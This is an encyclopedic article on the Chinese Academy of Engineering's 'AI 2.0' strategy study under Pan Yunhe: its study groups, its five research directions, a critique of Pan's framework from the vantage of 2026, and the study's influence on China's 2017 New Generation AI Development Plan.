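# The Chinese Academy of Engineering and the "AI 2.0" strategy studies

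## The academy and the start of the AI 2.0 study, 2015 to 2016

The Chinese Academy of Engineering (CAE, "the academy") is China's national academy for engineers and advises the government on technology. Between December 2015 and April 2018 it ran a strategic study of artificial intelligence (AI) under Pan Yunhe, a computer scientist and former executive vice president of the academy. Pan called the new stage he saw the field entering "AI 2.0". In May 2016 his team sent the government a proposal for a national AI research programme. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan with the same five research directions that Pan had used to organise his study groups.

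### The academy and its members

China founded the academy in Beijing on 3 June 1994 with 96 members, according to China Daily's *This Day, That Year* (2019). Thirty of them already belonged to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, founded in 1949. The inauguration was a joint meeting of the two academies. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *The 7th General Assembly* (2009) lists President Jiang Zemin and Premier Li Peng among the speakers.

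The Chinese Academy of Sciences elects scientists and runs research institutes, three of which supplied people to Pan's study. The Chinese Academy of Engineering has no laboratories and consists of its members, a headquarters and a strategic consulting centre. The last two are the only spending units in its annual budget, *中国工程院2026年部门预算* (2026). About 472 million yuan, or 81 percent of that year's central government appropriation, goes to a single item that covers members' advisory work, a data platform and journals. Both academies give advice, and they overlapped on AI. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Recommendations for the Development of the AI Industry in China* (2019) came out of a separate study under Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University.

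The academy advises the state, has the rank of a ministry and sits directly under the State Council. Its members meet every second year as a General Assembly, which elects the president and vice presidents, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering's *Structure*. The State Council issues their appointments, most recently in July 2026, as The Beijing News' *张玉卓任中国工程院院长* (2026) reported. A Communist Party group inside the academy decides on its main advisory rules and yearly spending plans, under the Chinese Academy of Engineering's *中国工程院院士科技咨询工作管理规定* (2025).

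Members hold the title of academician for life. The academy has about a thousand living members in nine divisions, the largest of which is information and electronic engineering. It elects new members every two years. *两院修章程立新规* (Sun, 2014) reports that in June 2014 both academies stopped allowing ministries, local governments, research institutes and universities to nominate candidates. Since then, only current members and learned societies that the academy asks can make nominations.

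Three of the academy's journals matter for the AI study. *Engineering*, the English-language flagship, published Pan's statement of the idea, *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (2016). *Strategic Study of CAE*, mostly in Chinese, publishes papers from advisory projects. *Frontiers of Information Technology and Electronic Engineering* covers the information division's field, and the academy publishes it jointly with Zhejiang University, where Pan works.

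### How a major consulting project works

The academy gives advice through projects, and it starts more than 200 a year, according to the 2026 budget. Major consulting projects are the larger of its two standard kinds. The academy's *中国工程院科技战略咨询项目管理办法* (2025) describes the current procedure, which is roughly as follows.

1. Each year a consulting committee draws up a list of suggested topics. Some come down from the Party leadership and the State Council, while ministries and members suggest others.
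2. An academician applies to lead a project. A major one needs at least ten academicians from at least three divisions, and outsiders may lead no more than about a third of its study groups.
3. Reviewers judge whether China needs the study, whether the plan is sound and whether the budget is reasonable. The committee turns their verdict into a recommendation, and the Party group decides.
4. The parties sign a task book, in effect a contract, which fixes the goals, the money and the measures of success. The academy then pays the host institution, often a university.
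5. The study groups make field visits and hold meetings, normally for one to two years.
6. The team writes a full report and a short version of about 3,000 characters. It must also send at least one recommendation or report to the Party's central leadership and the State Council, and the rules tell it to pass results upward promptly.
7. Reviewers check the content and the accounts. If they are satisfied, the committee accepts the project and the academy closes it. Three failures in either review end it.

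These rules came ten years after the AI study, so the exact thresholds may not have applied to Pan. The basic procedure is older than the rules. The Chinese Academy of Engineering's *院士科技咨询专项经费管理办法* (2020), a set of funding rules, already includes the approval, the signed task book and the final evaluation. The academy's *中国工程院咨询研究项目任务书* (2018) is a surviving task book for a small poverty-relief project in Yunnan province. It divides 1.5 million yuan between two study groups and gives each a leader and a deadline.

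The government does not have to take the academy's advice. Xu Kuangdi, a metallurgist and former mayor of Shanghai who was the academy's president from 2002 to 2010, said in an interview, *中国智库的历史、现状与未来展望* (2016), that leaders do not accept every recommendation and that one they turn down may still be right. His example was the economist Ma Yinchu, who warned in the 1950s that China's population was growing too fast. Ma was publicly denounced, and the government adopted birth control more than a decade later. Xu wanted advisers to offer several options and point out a policy's bad side effects, instead of explaining why the leaders' speeches were correct.

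He also described a case where the system worked as intended. When migrant workers were moving in large numbers to cities that gave them no residents' rights, the academy set up a study of urbanisation. Its teams toured cities in the east, the centre and the west. They recommended clusters of cities of different sizes and limits on the largest, and the national leaders at the time approved.

The academy's present incentives are hard to reconcile with Xu's defence of unwelcome advice. Under the Chinese Academy of Engineering's 2025 rules, teams should aim either for a *pishi* (批示), a senior official's written comment on a document instructing subordinates how to act on it, or for adoption in a ministry's policy. In its call for 2026 projects, the academy's Guangdong branch goes further and requires at least one *approving* comment from a national, ministerial or provincial leader (中国工程科技发展战略广东研究院,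 2025). A team that needs a leader's approval to fulfil its contract has a reason to propose what the leader already likes. It is unknown whether anyone held Pan's team to such a target in 2016, but Chinese advisory teams certainly hoped for a favourable *pishi*.

### Pan Yunhe and the commissioning of the study

Pan was born in Hangzhou in 1946 and made his career in AI and computer graphics at Zhejiang University, where he was president from 1995 to 2006. He was then the academy's executive vice president until June 2014. He chaired the 27-member expert committee that the science ministry announced in November 2017, and CSET's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee* lists him first.

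The inside account of how Pan's study began comes from one set of slides, Wu (2019), *交叉汇聚推动人工智能创新发展*. Wu Fei, a computer scientist at Zhejiang University and a close colleague of Pan, prepared them for a workshop on research grants in January 2019. A review article by Wu, Yang and colleagues (2018), *人工智能的回顾与展望*, lists Wu Fei and Pan at the same university institute, and its other authors include two leaders of Pan's study groups. Wu Fei was in a good position to know the dates and had no reason to play the study down.

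Wu traces the idea to July 2015, when Pan discussed "AI 2.0" with Xu Kuangdi and Zhou Ji. Zhou was then the academy's president and Xu was his predecessor, and Pan had been executive vice president under both. The formal application came later. In the Xu interview, Xu says that at the time he also chaired a new committee that advised on how ministries should divide up research money and sent its suggestions directly to Liu Yandong, the vice premier in charge of science. He does not mention the AI study there, so it is unclear whether he ever used the committee to advance it.

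The academy approved the project, titled "Research on the Development Strategy of China's AI 2.0", on 21 December 2015. Six weeks earlier, on 9 November, a Party reform group chaired by Xi Jinping had made the academy one of the first members of a pilot scheme for national think tanks. The new status very likely made the academy keener on a large and visible study, though no document connects the two. The approval came almost three months before Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, so that match, which is often credited with China's turn to AI, cannot have prompted this study.

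The kick-off meeting took place in Beijing on 22 March 2016, a week after the match ended. Pan presented the overall plan, and six groups presented their own. Pan also led a seventh group, for synthesis, which brought together the leaders of the other six.

| Group | Leader | Deputies |
|---|---|---|
| Big-data intelligence | Pan Yunhe, Zhejiang University | Chen Chun, Tan Jianrong |
| Crowd intelligence (many people and machines linked by the internet) | Li Wei, Beihang University | Li Guojie |
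| Cross-media intelligence (text, images and sound together) | Gao Wen, Peking University | He Xingui |
| Human-machine hybrid-augmented intelligence | Zheng Nanning, Xi'an Jiaotong University | Xu Yangsheng |
| Autonomous intelligent systems | Wu Cheng, Tsinghua University | Sun Youxian, Wang Tianran |
| Applications | Li Bohu, China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation | Xu Zhilei, Sun Jiulin, Li Lanjuan, Wu Zhiqiang |
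| Synthesis | Pan Yunhe | The leaders of the other groups |

Wu is the only source for the dates of the first conversation, the approval, the kick-off and the final acceptance. His timeline has at least one slip, since one heading stops at April 2017 but the entries under it run to April 2018. However, a second source supports his September 2016 date for the founding of an AI 2.0 expert committee. Fudan University's *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016) describes the founding meeting, which the academy hosted on 1 September. According to this notice, the science ministry had commissioned the academy to draw up a strategy reaching to 2030. The notice also lists six topics that match Wu's first six groups. Beihang University's *Research on the development strategy of artificial intelligence 2.0 in China* (2018), a brief entry on a professor's project page, confirms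 little beyond the study's title. The outline therefore seems reliable, and the exact days are probably right.

### What the choice of groups favoured

The five research directions were there from the start and roughly matched the names of the groups, which arrived at the kick-off with plans already written. Wu probably didn't tidy up the names in 2019 to fit the government's later plan, since his summary of the kick-off uses slightly different and clumsier labels for the same five subjects, and Fudan had the same list by September 2016. Pan and his colleagues therefore chose the priorities first and had the groups develop them, rather than surveying the whole of AI before choosing.

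Wu names seventeen leaders and deputies, who were senior and mostly academics. Twelve came from universities (five of them from Zhejiang University), three from institutes of the Academy of Sciences, and two from the defence sector. Li Bohu's corporation makes missiles, and Xu Zhilei's employer, the China Academy of Engineering Physics, develops nuclear weapons. None came from Baidu, Alibaba or Tencent, which is odd for a study whose central claim was that the internet and big data had changed AI. The applications group included a doctor (Li Lanjuan) and an urban planner (Wu Zhiqiang), but no lawyer, economist or philosopher held a leading post in the study.

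Automation and manufacturing were well represented among the group leaders. All three people in charge of the autonomous systems group came from control engineering or robotics, and Li Bohu's field was simulation and computer-aided manufacturing. Machine learning, the fastest-moving part of AI in 2016, had no group of its own and came mainly under big data. An academy of engineers would naturally favour factories, vehicles and cities, and a rule that academicians lead most groups tends to reinforce this, since they are usually elected late in their careers. Xu Kuangdi recognised the weakness, telling his interviewer that academicians often know little about conditions on the ground and that he wanted at least a third of any team he led to be young. The working members of Pan's groups may well have been younger and more varied than their leaders, but Wu does not list them.

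### The early proposal

Wu writes that "leaders" at the kick-off suggested that AI work should "lay eggs along the way" (沿途下蛋) and spread into use. The phrase is common in Chinese science policy and means that a long project should produce usable results as it goes. Wu does not say who these leaders were. They could have been the academy's own or visitors from the government. The difference matters a little, because government visitors would have been helping to set the timetable for advice that the government would later receive.

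The team decided to write to the central leadership at once. In mid-May 2016, about eight weeks after the kick-off, it submitted a proposal that China launch a major science and technology programme called "China AI 2.0". This was consistent with the academy's way of working, and the present rules ask teams to report early. But eight weeks is hardly enough for six groups to do field visits, debate and write up findings, so the proposal must have drawn mostly on what Pan and the other leaders had believed when they designed the study, together with whatever the groups had prepared since December.

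By July 2016 the team was in Shanghai to hear the central leaders' written response. The groups continued working on the longer study, which came to ten chapters. The academy accepted it in April 2018, nine months after the State Council published its national plan.

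## What "AI 2.0" meant: the argument and the five research directions

Pan published the reasoning behind the study in *Engineering* in December 2016, seven months after his team sent its proposal to the government. In the five-page paper, he reviews the history of AI and its failures and defines AI 2.0 as a new generation of AI based on a new information environment and new goals. The definition mentions no method, not even deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), which he calls the hottest technology in industry elsewhere in the paper.

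### Three setbacks and one explanation

The "information environment" is roughly the data, devices and networks that surround AI at a given time. Pan claims that AI's setbacks consistently came from a mismatch between AI and this environment. He grants that research also drives the field, but holds that the environment and the social goals that accompany it always have more influence. He gives three cases.

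In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council. In Pan's summary, Lighthill thought work on automation and the nervous system was worthwhile but disappointing, and wanted work on robots cancelled. Pan comments only that AI was still in its infancy. Lighthill's best-known technical complaint was the "combinatorial explosion", meaning that a program can solve a small puzzle by searching through the possibilities, but a larger puzzle has far too many to search. This complaint is about algorithms and computing power and has little to do with the environment.

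Japan's fifth-generation computer project, begun in 1982, aimed to build a machine with 1,000 processors that could reason over a billion pieces of information, listen and speak. By 1992 it had spent 850 million dollars without solving the main technical problems. Pan concludes that innovation and software should lead, with hardware in support. He may be right, but that is a lesson about how to run a research programme. The usual explanation for the failure is that ordinary computers got faster so quickly that a special reasoning machine lost its advantage, which is again a matter of computing power.

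Cyc fits much better. This project, begun in 1984, tried to write down all of human common sense by hand so that a computer could reason with it. Pan says that search engines and big data overtook it, and concludes that machines should gather knowledge from their environment automatically instead of getting it from experts. (He places Cyc at Stanford University. Douglas Lenat, who had taught there, in fact started it at MCC, a research consortium in Texas.)

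So the premise explains one of the three cases. In 1973 there was probably too little digital data for any algorithm to get far, but computers were also far too slow, so that case can't show which shortage mattered more.

The successes Pan cites are also mixed evidence. One is Google's 2013 purchase of DNNresearch, the tiny company of the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton and two students had won an image-recognition contest the year before. They needed more than a million labelled photographs, mostly from the web, which supports Pan's argument, but they also needed graphics chips to train the network. AlphaGo first learned from records of games people had played online, then improved by playing against itself. In October 2017 its successor, AlphaGo Zero, dropped the human games and won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. It generated its data through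 computation and took only the rules of Go from the environment.

The premise appealed to a Chinese adviser because, if the environment matters more than research, a country with many internet users, factories and growing cities can lead in AI even if its laboratories are behind. Pan doesn't say this outright, but his case for a Chinese programme relies on such evidence: more than 330 cities were building "intelligent city" systems, and sales of industrial robots rose 54 percent in 2014, to 56,000.

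### Four changes outside the laboratory

Pan names four outside changes that were pushing AI into its new stage. One was the spread of phones, sensors, wearable devices and networks, which Pan argued had added cyberspace as a third part of a world that had been only physical and human. To give an example that is not Pan's, a city planner used to learn about a traffic jam by sitting in it or hearing from someone who had. Now road sensors and phones report the jam directly to a computer, which can change the traffic lights in response. Pan expected interaction among the three parts to produce new kinds of computing, including augmented reality and systems with a "man in the loop".

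AI was also now in demand in hospitals, factories, transport and cities, and these needs were replacing academic curiosity as the motive for research. The field's goals were shifting from imitating human intelligence on a computer to building systems that combine people, machines and networks. Finally, AI had far more data to work with, much of it sound and pictures. Pan thought this would challenge the Turing test, which judges a machine by its written conversation.

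The first and last of these four causes largely coincide, because the new data come from the new sensors and networks. Researchers choose their goals, so by listing the change of goals among the outside forces, Pan makes a recommendation look like a trend that was happening anyway.

### The five directions

Each direction is meant to replace or extend an older approach. The January 2017 special issue of *Frontiers of Information Technology and Electronic Engineering* provided some of the technical detail in six review papers and five research papers. Pan (2017) introduced them in *Special issue on artificial intelligence 2.0* and described AI 2.0 as more "explainable, robust, open, and general" than earlier AI.

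**Big-data intelligence** starts from deep learning, which in 2016 was powerful but hard to explain and often failed outside its training conditions. One of Pan's examples is AlphaGo, which he credits with an intuitive sense of the next move and a running estimate of its chance of winning. The other is DeepMind software that adjusted 120 variables in Google's data centres, including fans, cooling and windows. He wanted research on turning data into knowledge, and knowledge into intelligent behaviour, for use in medicine, the economy and cities.

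**Crowd intelligence** comes from large groups working through the internet rather than from a single mind or machine. In EyeWire, a game from Princeton University, 165,000 volunteers in 145 countries coloured in images of nerve cells from mammalian retinas so scientists could trace how the cells connect. Pan borrows a scale with three levels of difficulty: handing out small tasks, running complex workflows, and sustaining a community that solves problems. He wanted platforms that could keep such crowds orderly, safe and able to learn.

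Two papers in the special issue apply crowd intelligence to specific problems. As Pan summarises them, one is about assigning tasks to crowd workers while new workers keep arriving, and the other combines crowd labels with deep learning to decide which person or place an ambiguous name refers to. Pan was still working on the subject in 2023, when he argued in *Structure Analysis of Crowd Intelligence Systems* that human progress comes from better-structured crowds as well as greater individual knowledge.

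**Cross-media intelligence** would replace separate programs for text, pictures and sound with systems that learn and reason across all of them. Pan's main example is software that writes a description of a video. One method he cites uses "soft attention", in which the network gives more weight to some frames as it chooses each word. Another example is Pokémon Go, which draws creatures over a phone's camera picture. Pan credits "Chinese scientists" with the concept of cross-media computing, citing a 2008 paper he wrote with three colleagues.

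**Autonomous intelligent systems** were to take over from robots built like people or animals. Pan argues that most such robots had failed in use, and cites the US military, which went back to unmanned combat vehicles after its four-legged "mechanical mule". Drones and driverless vehicles had advanced much faster. He thought making existing machinery intelligent was cheaper and easier, and urged Chinese manufacturers to take note. In line with this approach, one paper in the special issue presents, as Pan describes it, a method that combines data from a car's cameras, laser scanner and digital maps, and checks that they agree on both geometry and what the objects are. The car can then work out where it is and what is in its way.

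The aim of **human-machine hybrid-augmented intelligence** is a partnership between person and machine that does better than either alone, instead of a machine that thinks like a person. Pan writes this as "1 + 1 > 2", and lists wearable devices, exoskeletons, intelligent vehicles and surgery shared between a doctor and a machine. None of the six reviews in the special issue is devoted to this direction, although Zheng Nanning led a study group on it.

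*Human–Machine Hybrid Augmented Intelligence*, a later chapter from Zheng's university and Zhejiang University, divides the direction into two kinds of system. One is the human-in-the-loop system, in which a person is part of the working process. With medical scans, for instance, the software could settle the clear cases, send the doubtful ones to a doctor and learn from the doctor's corrections. The doctor would spend time on the cases the software handles worst, and the software should need less help as it learns. The benefit depends on how reliably the software detects doubtful cases, because the doctor never sees the mistakes it classes as clear.

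The other kind is brain-inspired, meaning that designers build some aspect of how people perceive, remember or reason into the program itself. The chapter counts both kinds as putting human intelligence into a machine, but a brain-inspired program may run with no person involved. That is very close to simulating human intelligence on a computer, the goal that Pan said the field was leaving behind.

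The directions overlap. Pan puts intelligent vehicles under hybrid intelligence and unmanned vehicles under autonomous systems, and lists robotics and "aided education" as applications of both. This hardly matters for dividing work among study groups, but the scheme is rather weak as a theory of where AI was going. Big-data intelligence is mostly about method, cross-media intelligence is about types of input, and the other three are about who or what does the work.

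### Joining data with knowledge

Pan's technical aim throughout was machine learning that combines data with human knowledge, so that the results are easier to explain and apply more widely. A network trained on data finds patterns from the bottom up, while rules and facts guide it from the top down.

Pan co-wrote the special issue's review of big-data intelligence, *Challenges and opportunities* (2017), with Zhuang, Wu and Chen. The review sets out three shifts, in which AI would move from shallow computation to reasoning with deep networks, from data alone to data combined with logical rules, and from systems built for one task to artificial general intelligence (AGI). It describes AGI as the ability to learn from experience, a much lower bar than matching people at most intellectual work. The term in the Chinese abstract is 强人工智能, literally "strong AI".

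Explanation can also come from examining a trained network, without adding any knowledge to it. Pan (2018), his editorial to the following year's special issue, introduces a survey of such work, including ways to visualise what a network has learned and to diagnose its faults. Pan's own proposal took the other route. Pan (2020), in *Multiple Knowledge Representation of Artificial Intelligence*, wants AI to hold knowledge in three linked forms:

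- A knowledge graph is a network of named things and the relations between them. It is explicit, and a program can reason with it. Pan compares it to the memory of facts and meanings.
- Visual knowledge consists of three-dimensional shapes and their movements. It is also explicit, and he compares it to the memory of scenes.
- A deep neural network is good at recognising images and sounds but hard to interpret. He compares it to perception and short-term memory.

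Visual knowledge is his own idea and goes back at least to 1991, when he argued that people cannot derive every verbal statement from other verbal statements, and that many come only from mental images. To take an example that isn't his, people judging whether a sofa will go round the bend in a staircase tend to picture it turning.

Pan uses the cat to show how the three forms would work together.

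1. The system builds a three-dimensional model of a cat, with its form, structure and movements, from pictures taken at different angles.
2. The model generates many new images of the cat, and the neural network learns from these too.
3. The knowledge graph records that cats, tigers and leopards belong to one family, so the system infers that they have similar shapes and movements.
4. "Appropriate modifications" to the cat model give models of a tiger and a leopard, and the system can learn to recognise them from few pictures or none.

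The fourth step is the difficult one, because to modify a cat into a tiger the system must already know how tigers differ from cats, and the paper does not explain where that knowledge would come from. Family membership is also a poor guide to shape, since pugs and wolves belong to the same family. The paper is a two-page commentary and reports no experiment. The first two steps are sound enough, as engineers do train networks on generated images. But models trained on very large collections of captioned pictures have since learned to recognise unfamiliar things from a few examples, or just from a description, without a separate knowledge graph or a stock of three-dimensional models.

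### The framework beside the AI of December 2026

Pan does not compare AI 2.0 with today's AI in these papers, so the comparison here is hindsight. Cross-media intelligence looks like his best prediction. He was right that it would become central, and the leading models now take in text, images and sound together. So far he has also been right about human-machine work. Programmers, scientists and office workers use AI as a partner every day, and more than a billion people use it in some form. But "hybrid" suggests something closer to the body than a chat window, and Pan did expect AI 2.0 to become part of the human body in some cases.

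The results for autonomous systems are mixed. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in Chinese and American cities, as he would have hoped. But Chinese companies such as Unitree sell large numbers of four-legged and humanoid robots, the type he had advised against.

Pan did not foresee the general-purpose language model, a single network trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next, which can translate, program, answer questions and plan. None of the five directions is about language. It comes up under cross-media intelligence as one medium among several, and in the introduction, where Pan says that Microsoft's chatbot Xiaobing (known in English as XiaoIce) is helping to replace the graphical interface with conversation. He saw this as a new way of operating computers rather than a route to more general AI. Few people saw that route in 2016, and the transformer, the network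 design behind today's models, appeared only in June 2017.

His premise was half right. The information environment was indispensable, because language models were trained on the text people had put on the internet, including Wikipedia and question-and-answer sites, which he had listed as examples of crowd intelligence. But that text existed for years before the models did. The models also needed the transformer and a willingness to spend huge sums on computing, and neither is among his four outside changes. The omission of computing power was especially serious for China, because since 2022 the United States has restricted its access to the most advanced AI chips.

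Pan hoped to join data with knowledge. Language models picked up most of their knowledge from text, without a knowledge graph to guide them, and they are still hard to explain. But developers now connect them to search engines, databases and programs that check mathematical proofs line by line. Combining a network that generates proofs with a checker that applies strict logical rules is fairly close to what Pan wanted, except that the knowledge is in a separate tool.

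### The 60-year forecast

In the passage on hybrid intelligence, Pan asks whether machines will surpass people. He considers it possible in specialised fields, but calls it "unlikely to occur in the next 60 years", or before about 2076, in general intelligence. His only argument for this number is that human intelligence is natural and biological and differs from the artificial kind. AI was 60 years old when he wrote, so he may simply have projected its past forward.

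Ten years on, Pan's forecast looks far too long. General-purpose models now finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. This does not strictly refute Pan, who said "unlikely" and never defined general intelligence. The models are still weaker at open-ended work where nobody can quickly check the answer, such as judging which research idea is worth pursuing. But the forecast will hold only if some such weakness lasts another fifty years, and his paper gives no reason to expect that.

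The academy's flagship journal was treating generality as a goal by June 2023. That month it published *Toward a More General Empowering Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which came from the academy's information division and Zhejiang University. The paper's reference list begins with an article on why general AI "will not be realized", followed by Pan's 2016 paper.

The forecast supports the hybrid direction in Pan's framework. If machines will not surpass people for 60 years, a person and a machine together should keep outperforming a machine alone, which makes partnership the obvious goal. In chess, strong players working with computers once beat computers playing alone, but today a person adds little or nothing to the best programs. If the same happens in medicine or engineering, the reason for keeping a person in the loop becomes control over the machine. Pan's 2016 paper barely touches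 on that subject, but a 2021 paper in the academy's journal on the risks of AGI discusses it.

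## From the academy's proposal to the 2017 national plan

When Pan's paper appeared in December 2016, the government had already agreed to a national research programme on AI, the main request in his team's May proposal. The team studied the central leaders' written instructions at its Shanghai meeting on 17 July, according to Wu.

Wu doesn't reproduce the instructions, but his slide on the meeting includes a sentence saying roughly that rapid progress in AI will profoundly change human social life and the world. The national plan opens with almost the same words. Li Meng, a vice minister of science, attributed them to Xi Jinping at a press briefing on 21 July 2017, the day after the plan came out, according to a State Council Information Office transcript (2017). So Xi very probably commented on the academy's proposal himself, and the drafters put his comment at the top of the plan. Li mentioned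 several comments by Xi on AI, so the sentence could come from a different one, but Wu shows it as part of the response to this proposal.

Li's account of the proposal differs from Wu's. He dated it to July 2016 and credited it to Xu Kuangdi and other academicians, without mentioning Pan or the label "2.0". July may be when the leaders replied, or Xu may have sent a second version under his own name. Pan thanks Xu and Zhou Ji in his paper as people "without whom this work would not have been completed". Li also said that Liu Yandong, the vice premier who received suggestions from Xu's advisory committee, directly led the drafting of the plan. Xu's connection to Liu may well have helped, though nobody describes how.

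The leadership decided on both a research project and a national development plan, although the academy had asked only for the research. The science ministry, the National Development and Reform Commission (the economic planning ministry) and the academy wrote the plan together with other government bodies. Li said several hundred experts were involved, some of them from companies. The planning and expert committee first met at the academy in September 2016, during this phase.

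Three bodies then reviewed the text: a leading group on science reform, the State Council's executive meeting and the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's highest decision-making body. Wu lists them in that order, but Li puts the Standing Committee before the State Council. The State Council dated the document 8 July 2017 and published it on 20 July, fourteen months after the team sent in its proposal.

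### The sixteenth project

China's five-year plan for 2016 to 2020 listed 15 large projects to run until 2030, under the name Sci-Tech Innovation 2030. Wu divides them into six research projects, including quantum computing, brain science and a deep-sea station, and nine engineering projects, including big data, smart grids, and intelligent manufacturing and robots. Several of these were closely related to AI, but none was specifically about it.

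Li explained that the government could revise the list as science advanced, and that the central leadership had now added AI as a sixteenth project. This addition preceded the plan's publication. MIT Technology Review's *China's Go Masters and Researchers Are Optimistic about the Country's AI Future*, a report on AlphaGo's matches in China in May 2017, already mentions it.

The plan calls the resulting arrangement "1 + N". The 1 is the new AI project, which covers basic theory and widely useful techniques. The N is the related research that the state was already funding elsewhere, in fields such as chips, high-performance computing and robotics. Li expected local governments, companies and venture investors to pay for part of the AI project, and the central government to concentrate on core and long-term work.

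### What the plan took from Pan

Pan's five directions appear in the plan's opening, its goals for 2020, its lists of theories and technologies, and its description of the new project. The table gives two of these passages in English, from DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), by four specialists on Chinese technology policy.

| Pan's direction | Opening of the plan | List of basic theories |
|---|---|---|
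| Big-data intelligence | Big data-driven cognitive learning | Big data intelligence |
| Cross-media intelligence | Cross-media collaborative processing | Cross-media sensing and computing |
| Human-machine hybrid-augmented intelligence | Man-machine collaboration–strengthened intelligence | Hybrid and enhanced intelligence |
| Crowd intelligence | Swarm integrated intelligence | Swarm intelligence |
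| Autonomous intelligent systems | Autonomous intelligent systems | Autonomous coordination and control, and optimized decision-making |

"Swarm" and "crowd" translate the same Chinese word, 群体. In the plan's Chinese text, the big-data item uses the term 知识学习, literally "knowledge learning", which is closer to Pan's interest in turning data into knowledge than "cognitive learning" suggests. The list of basic theories also includes three subjects outside Pan's five: advanced machine learning, brain-inspired computing and quantum computing.

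Pan had wanted machine learning that was "both explainable and more general". Under advanced machine learning, the drafters asked for AI with "high interpretative and strong generalization capabilities". They placed his method of combining data with human knowledge under big-data intelligence. They also kept his argument that outside changes had brought AI to a new stage, but added supercomputing, which he had not mentioned, to the causes.

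Vice Minister Li followed Pan even more closely at the briefing. When a television reporter asked what "new generation" meant, Li described five shifts, including one from intelligent machines to human-machine collaboration and one from humanlike robots to autonomous systems. All five appear in the same order in the paper by Pan, who had led the academy's study. Li also repeated Pan's prediction that AI would read, manage and recombine human knowledge.

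Pan's groups had presented their plans under much the same headings in March 2016, months before the leadership ordered a national plan. This suggests that Pan did not take the shared wording from the ministries.

### What the plan added

Pan's paper gives market figures for 2014 and 2015 but no targets. The plan sets targets for three dates, including the sizes of the AI industry and of related industries.

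| Goal for | Technology | Core industry (yuan) | Related industries (yuan) | Law and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the world's best | Over 150 billion | Over 1 trillion | First norms and rules in some areas |
| 2025 | World-leading in some areas | Over 400 billion | Over 5 trillion | First system of laws and norms, and the ability to assess and control AI security |
| 2030 | World-leading overall | Over 1 trillion | Over 10 trillion | A more complete system |

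The plan also called for China to become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, in DigiChina's translation. The word translated as "primary", 主要, can also mean "major", and Chinese has no articles, so the goal may only have been to become *a* major centre.

The plan has a section on links between military and civilian research. Universities, research institutes, companies and arms makers were to set up regular contacts and pass AI technology between the military and civilian sectors, in both directions. The military uses in the plan include command, war games and equipment. Pan's paper mentions the military only in connection with American robots. The academy's groups may have discussed military uses more, since two of their leaders and deputies came from the defence sector.

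The 2017 plan also gives far more space to policing and social control. Pan had listed "intelligent security" as one of several applications. The plan's drafters expected AI to detect "group cognition and psychological changes" early enough for the authorities to react, and considered it irreplaceable for maintaining social stability.

On law and ethics, the plan calls for research into civil and criminal liability, privacy, and ways of tracing who is responsible when an AI system causes harm. Safety rules would come first for self-driving vehicles and service robots. A further section sets out a system for supervising the design of algorithms and the development and use of products. Regulators would hold designers accountable and monitor applications. The plan also calls for standard tests for AI systems and research into their risks, complexity and interpretability. It emphasizes jobs in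 the near term and social ethics in the long term.

It is uncertain who wrote these passages, but Pan's paper is an unlikely source. It cites two of Stephen Hawking's warnings about AI, but only as a sign of public excitement. Otherwise it mentions safety only in passing, as something that online crowds and car drivers need. The academy's full study may have contained more relevant material, though probably not much on law and ethics, given who led it.

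The ministries most likely wrote the safety passages, with American policy in mind. In October 2016 the White House had published an AI research plan with one strategy on ethics and law and another on safety, and in December it published a report on automation and jobs. Li confirmed that the drafters had studied foreign plans, although the lesson he emphasised was the need to recruit talented people. The safety passages also appear in a chapter on supporting measures, alongside tax breaks, technical standards and training, which ministries handle.

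When a reporter asked about a Baidu driverless car whose trip on a Beijing ring road had caused controversy, Li answered that the effects of AI were on the whole controllable and that in the long run technology creates far more jobs than it destroys.

### How much the academy caused

Wu and Pan, who took part in the process, give the most detailed account of how the proposal became the national plan. Li's briefing is better evidence that the plan came from the academicians' proposal, because he said so on behalf of a ministry that had its own claim to the plan. Early in 2016 the government already had a list of 15 priority research projects up to 2030, and AI was not among them, which also suggests that the proposal made a difference.

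In November 2017, the science ministry set up a 27-member Strategic Advisory Committee. Its members included Pan, the leaders of the five other subject groups in his study, and three of the deputies, so people who had held leading posts in the study filled a third of the seats. These appointments show whom the ministry trusted to advise on carrying out the plan, but they are weaker evidence of who shaped it, because the committee was formed four months after the plan was published.

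The government was also working on AI without the academy. In May 2016, the same month as the academy's proposal, several ministries issued a three-year programme for AI under the "Internet Plus" policy, which aimed to spread digital technology through the economy. The 2017 plan cites this programme as part of China's groundwork. At the annual meetings of China's parliament and its advisory body in spring 2016, the heads of Baidu and the speech-recognition company iFlytek had called for a national AI strategy. Even without the academy, the government would probably have issued some kind of plan, perhaps later and with more emphasis on industry.

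Journalists have more often credited AlphaGo. Quartz's *China got a wake up call on AI*, citing the New York Times, linked China's ambitions to the program's victories over Asian champions. South China Morning Post's *'Made in China 2025'* described the 3–0 defeat of the Chinese champion Ke Jie in 2017 as a "Sputnik-like moment" that set off a state-directed effort to catch up. The Ke Jie match came far too late to have started that effort, since it took place a year after the academy's proposal and less than two months before the State Council finished the plan.

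Lee Sedol's defeat by a machine at Go in March 2016 is a more likely influence. It may explain why the team wrote to the leadership so soon after the kick-off meeting, and it probably made the leaders more receptive to the letter, but it came too late to prompt the academy's study. The American reports appeared after the leadership had taken up the proposal, so they could have influenced only the plan's contents and urgency.

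The academy's influence was strongest on the research agenda and the decision to create a national AI project. It is much harder to find in the industry targets, the military section or the rules on safety.

### The project's money and the committee's meetings

The science ministry published its first call for research proposals under the new project on 12 October 2018. Wu lists 16 topics, of which seven are on theory, seven on shared technologies and two on chips. Many of the topics closely follow Pan's directions, including those on cause and effect in cross-media data, the emergence of crowd intelligence, and hybrid systems with a human in the loop.

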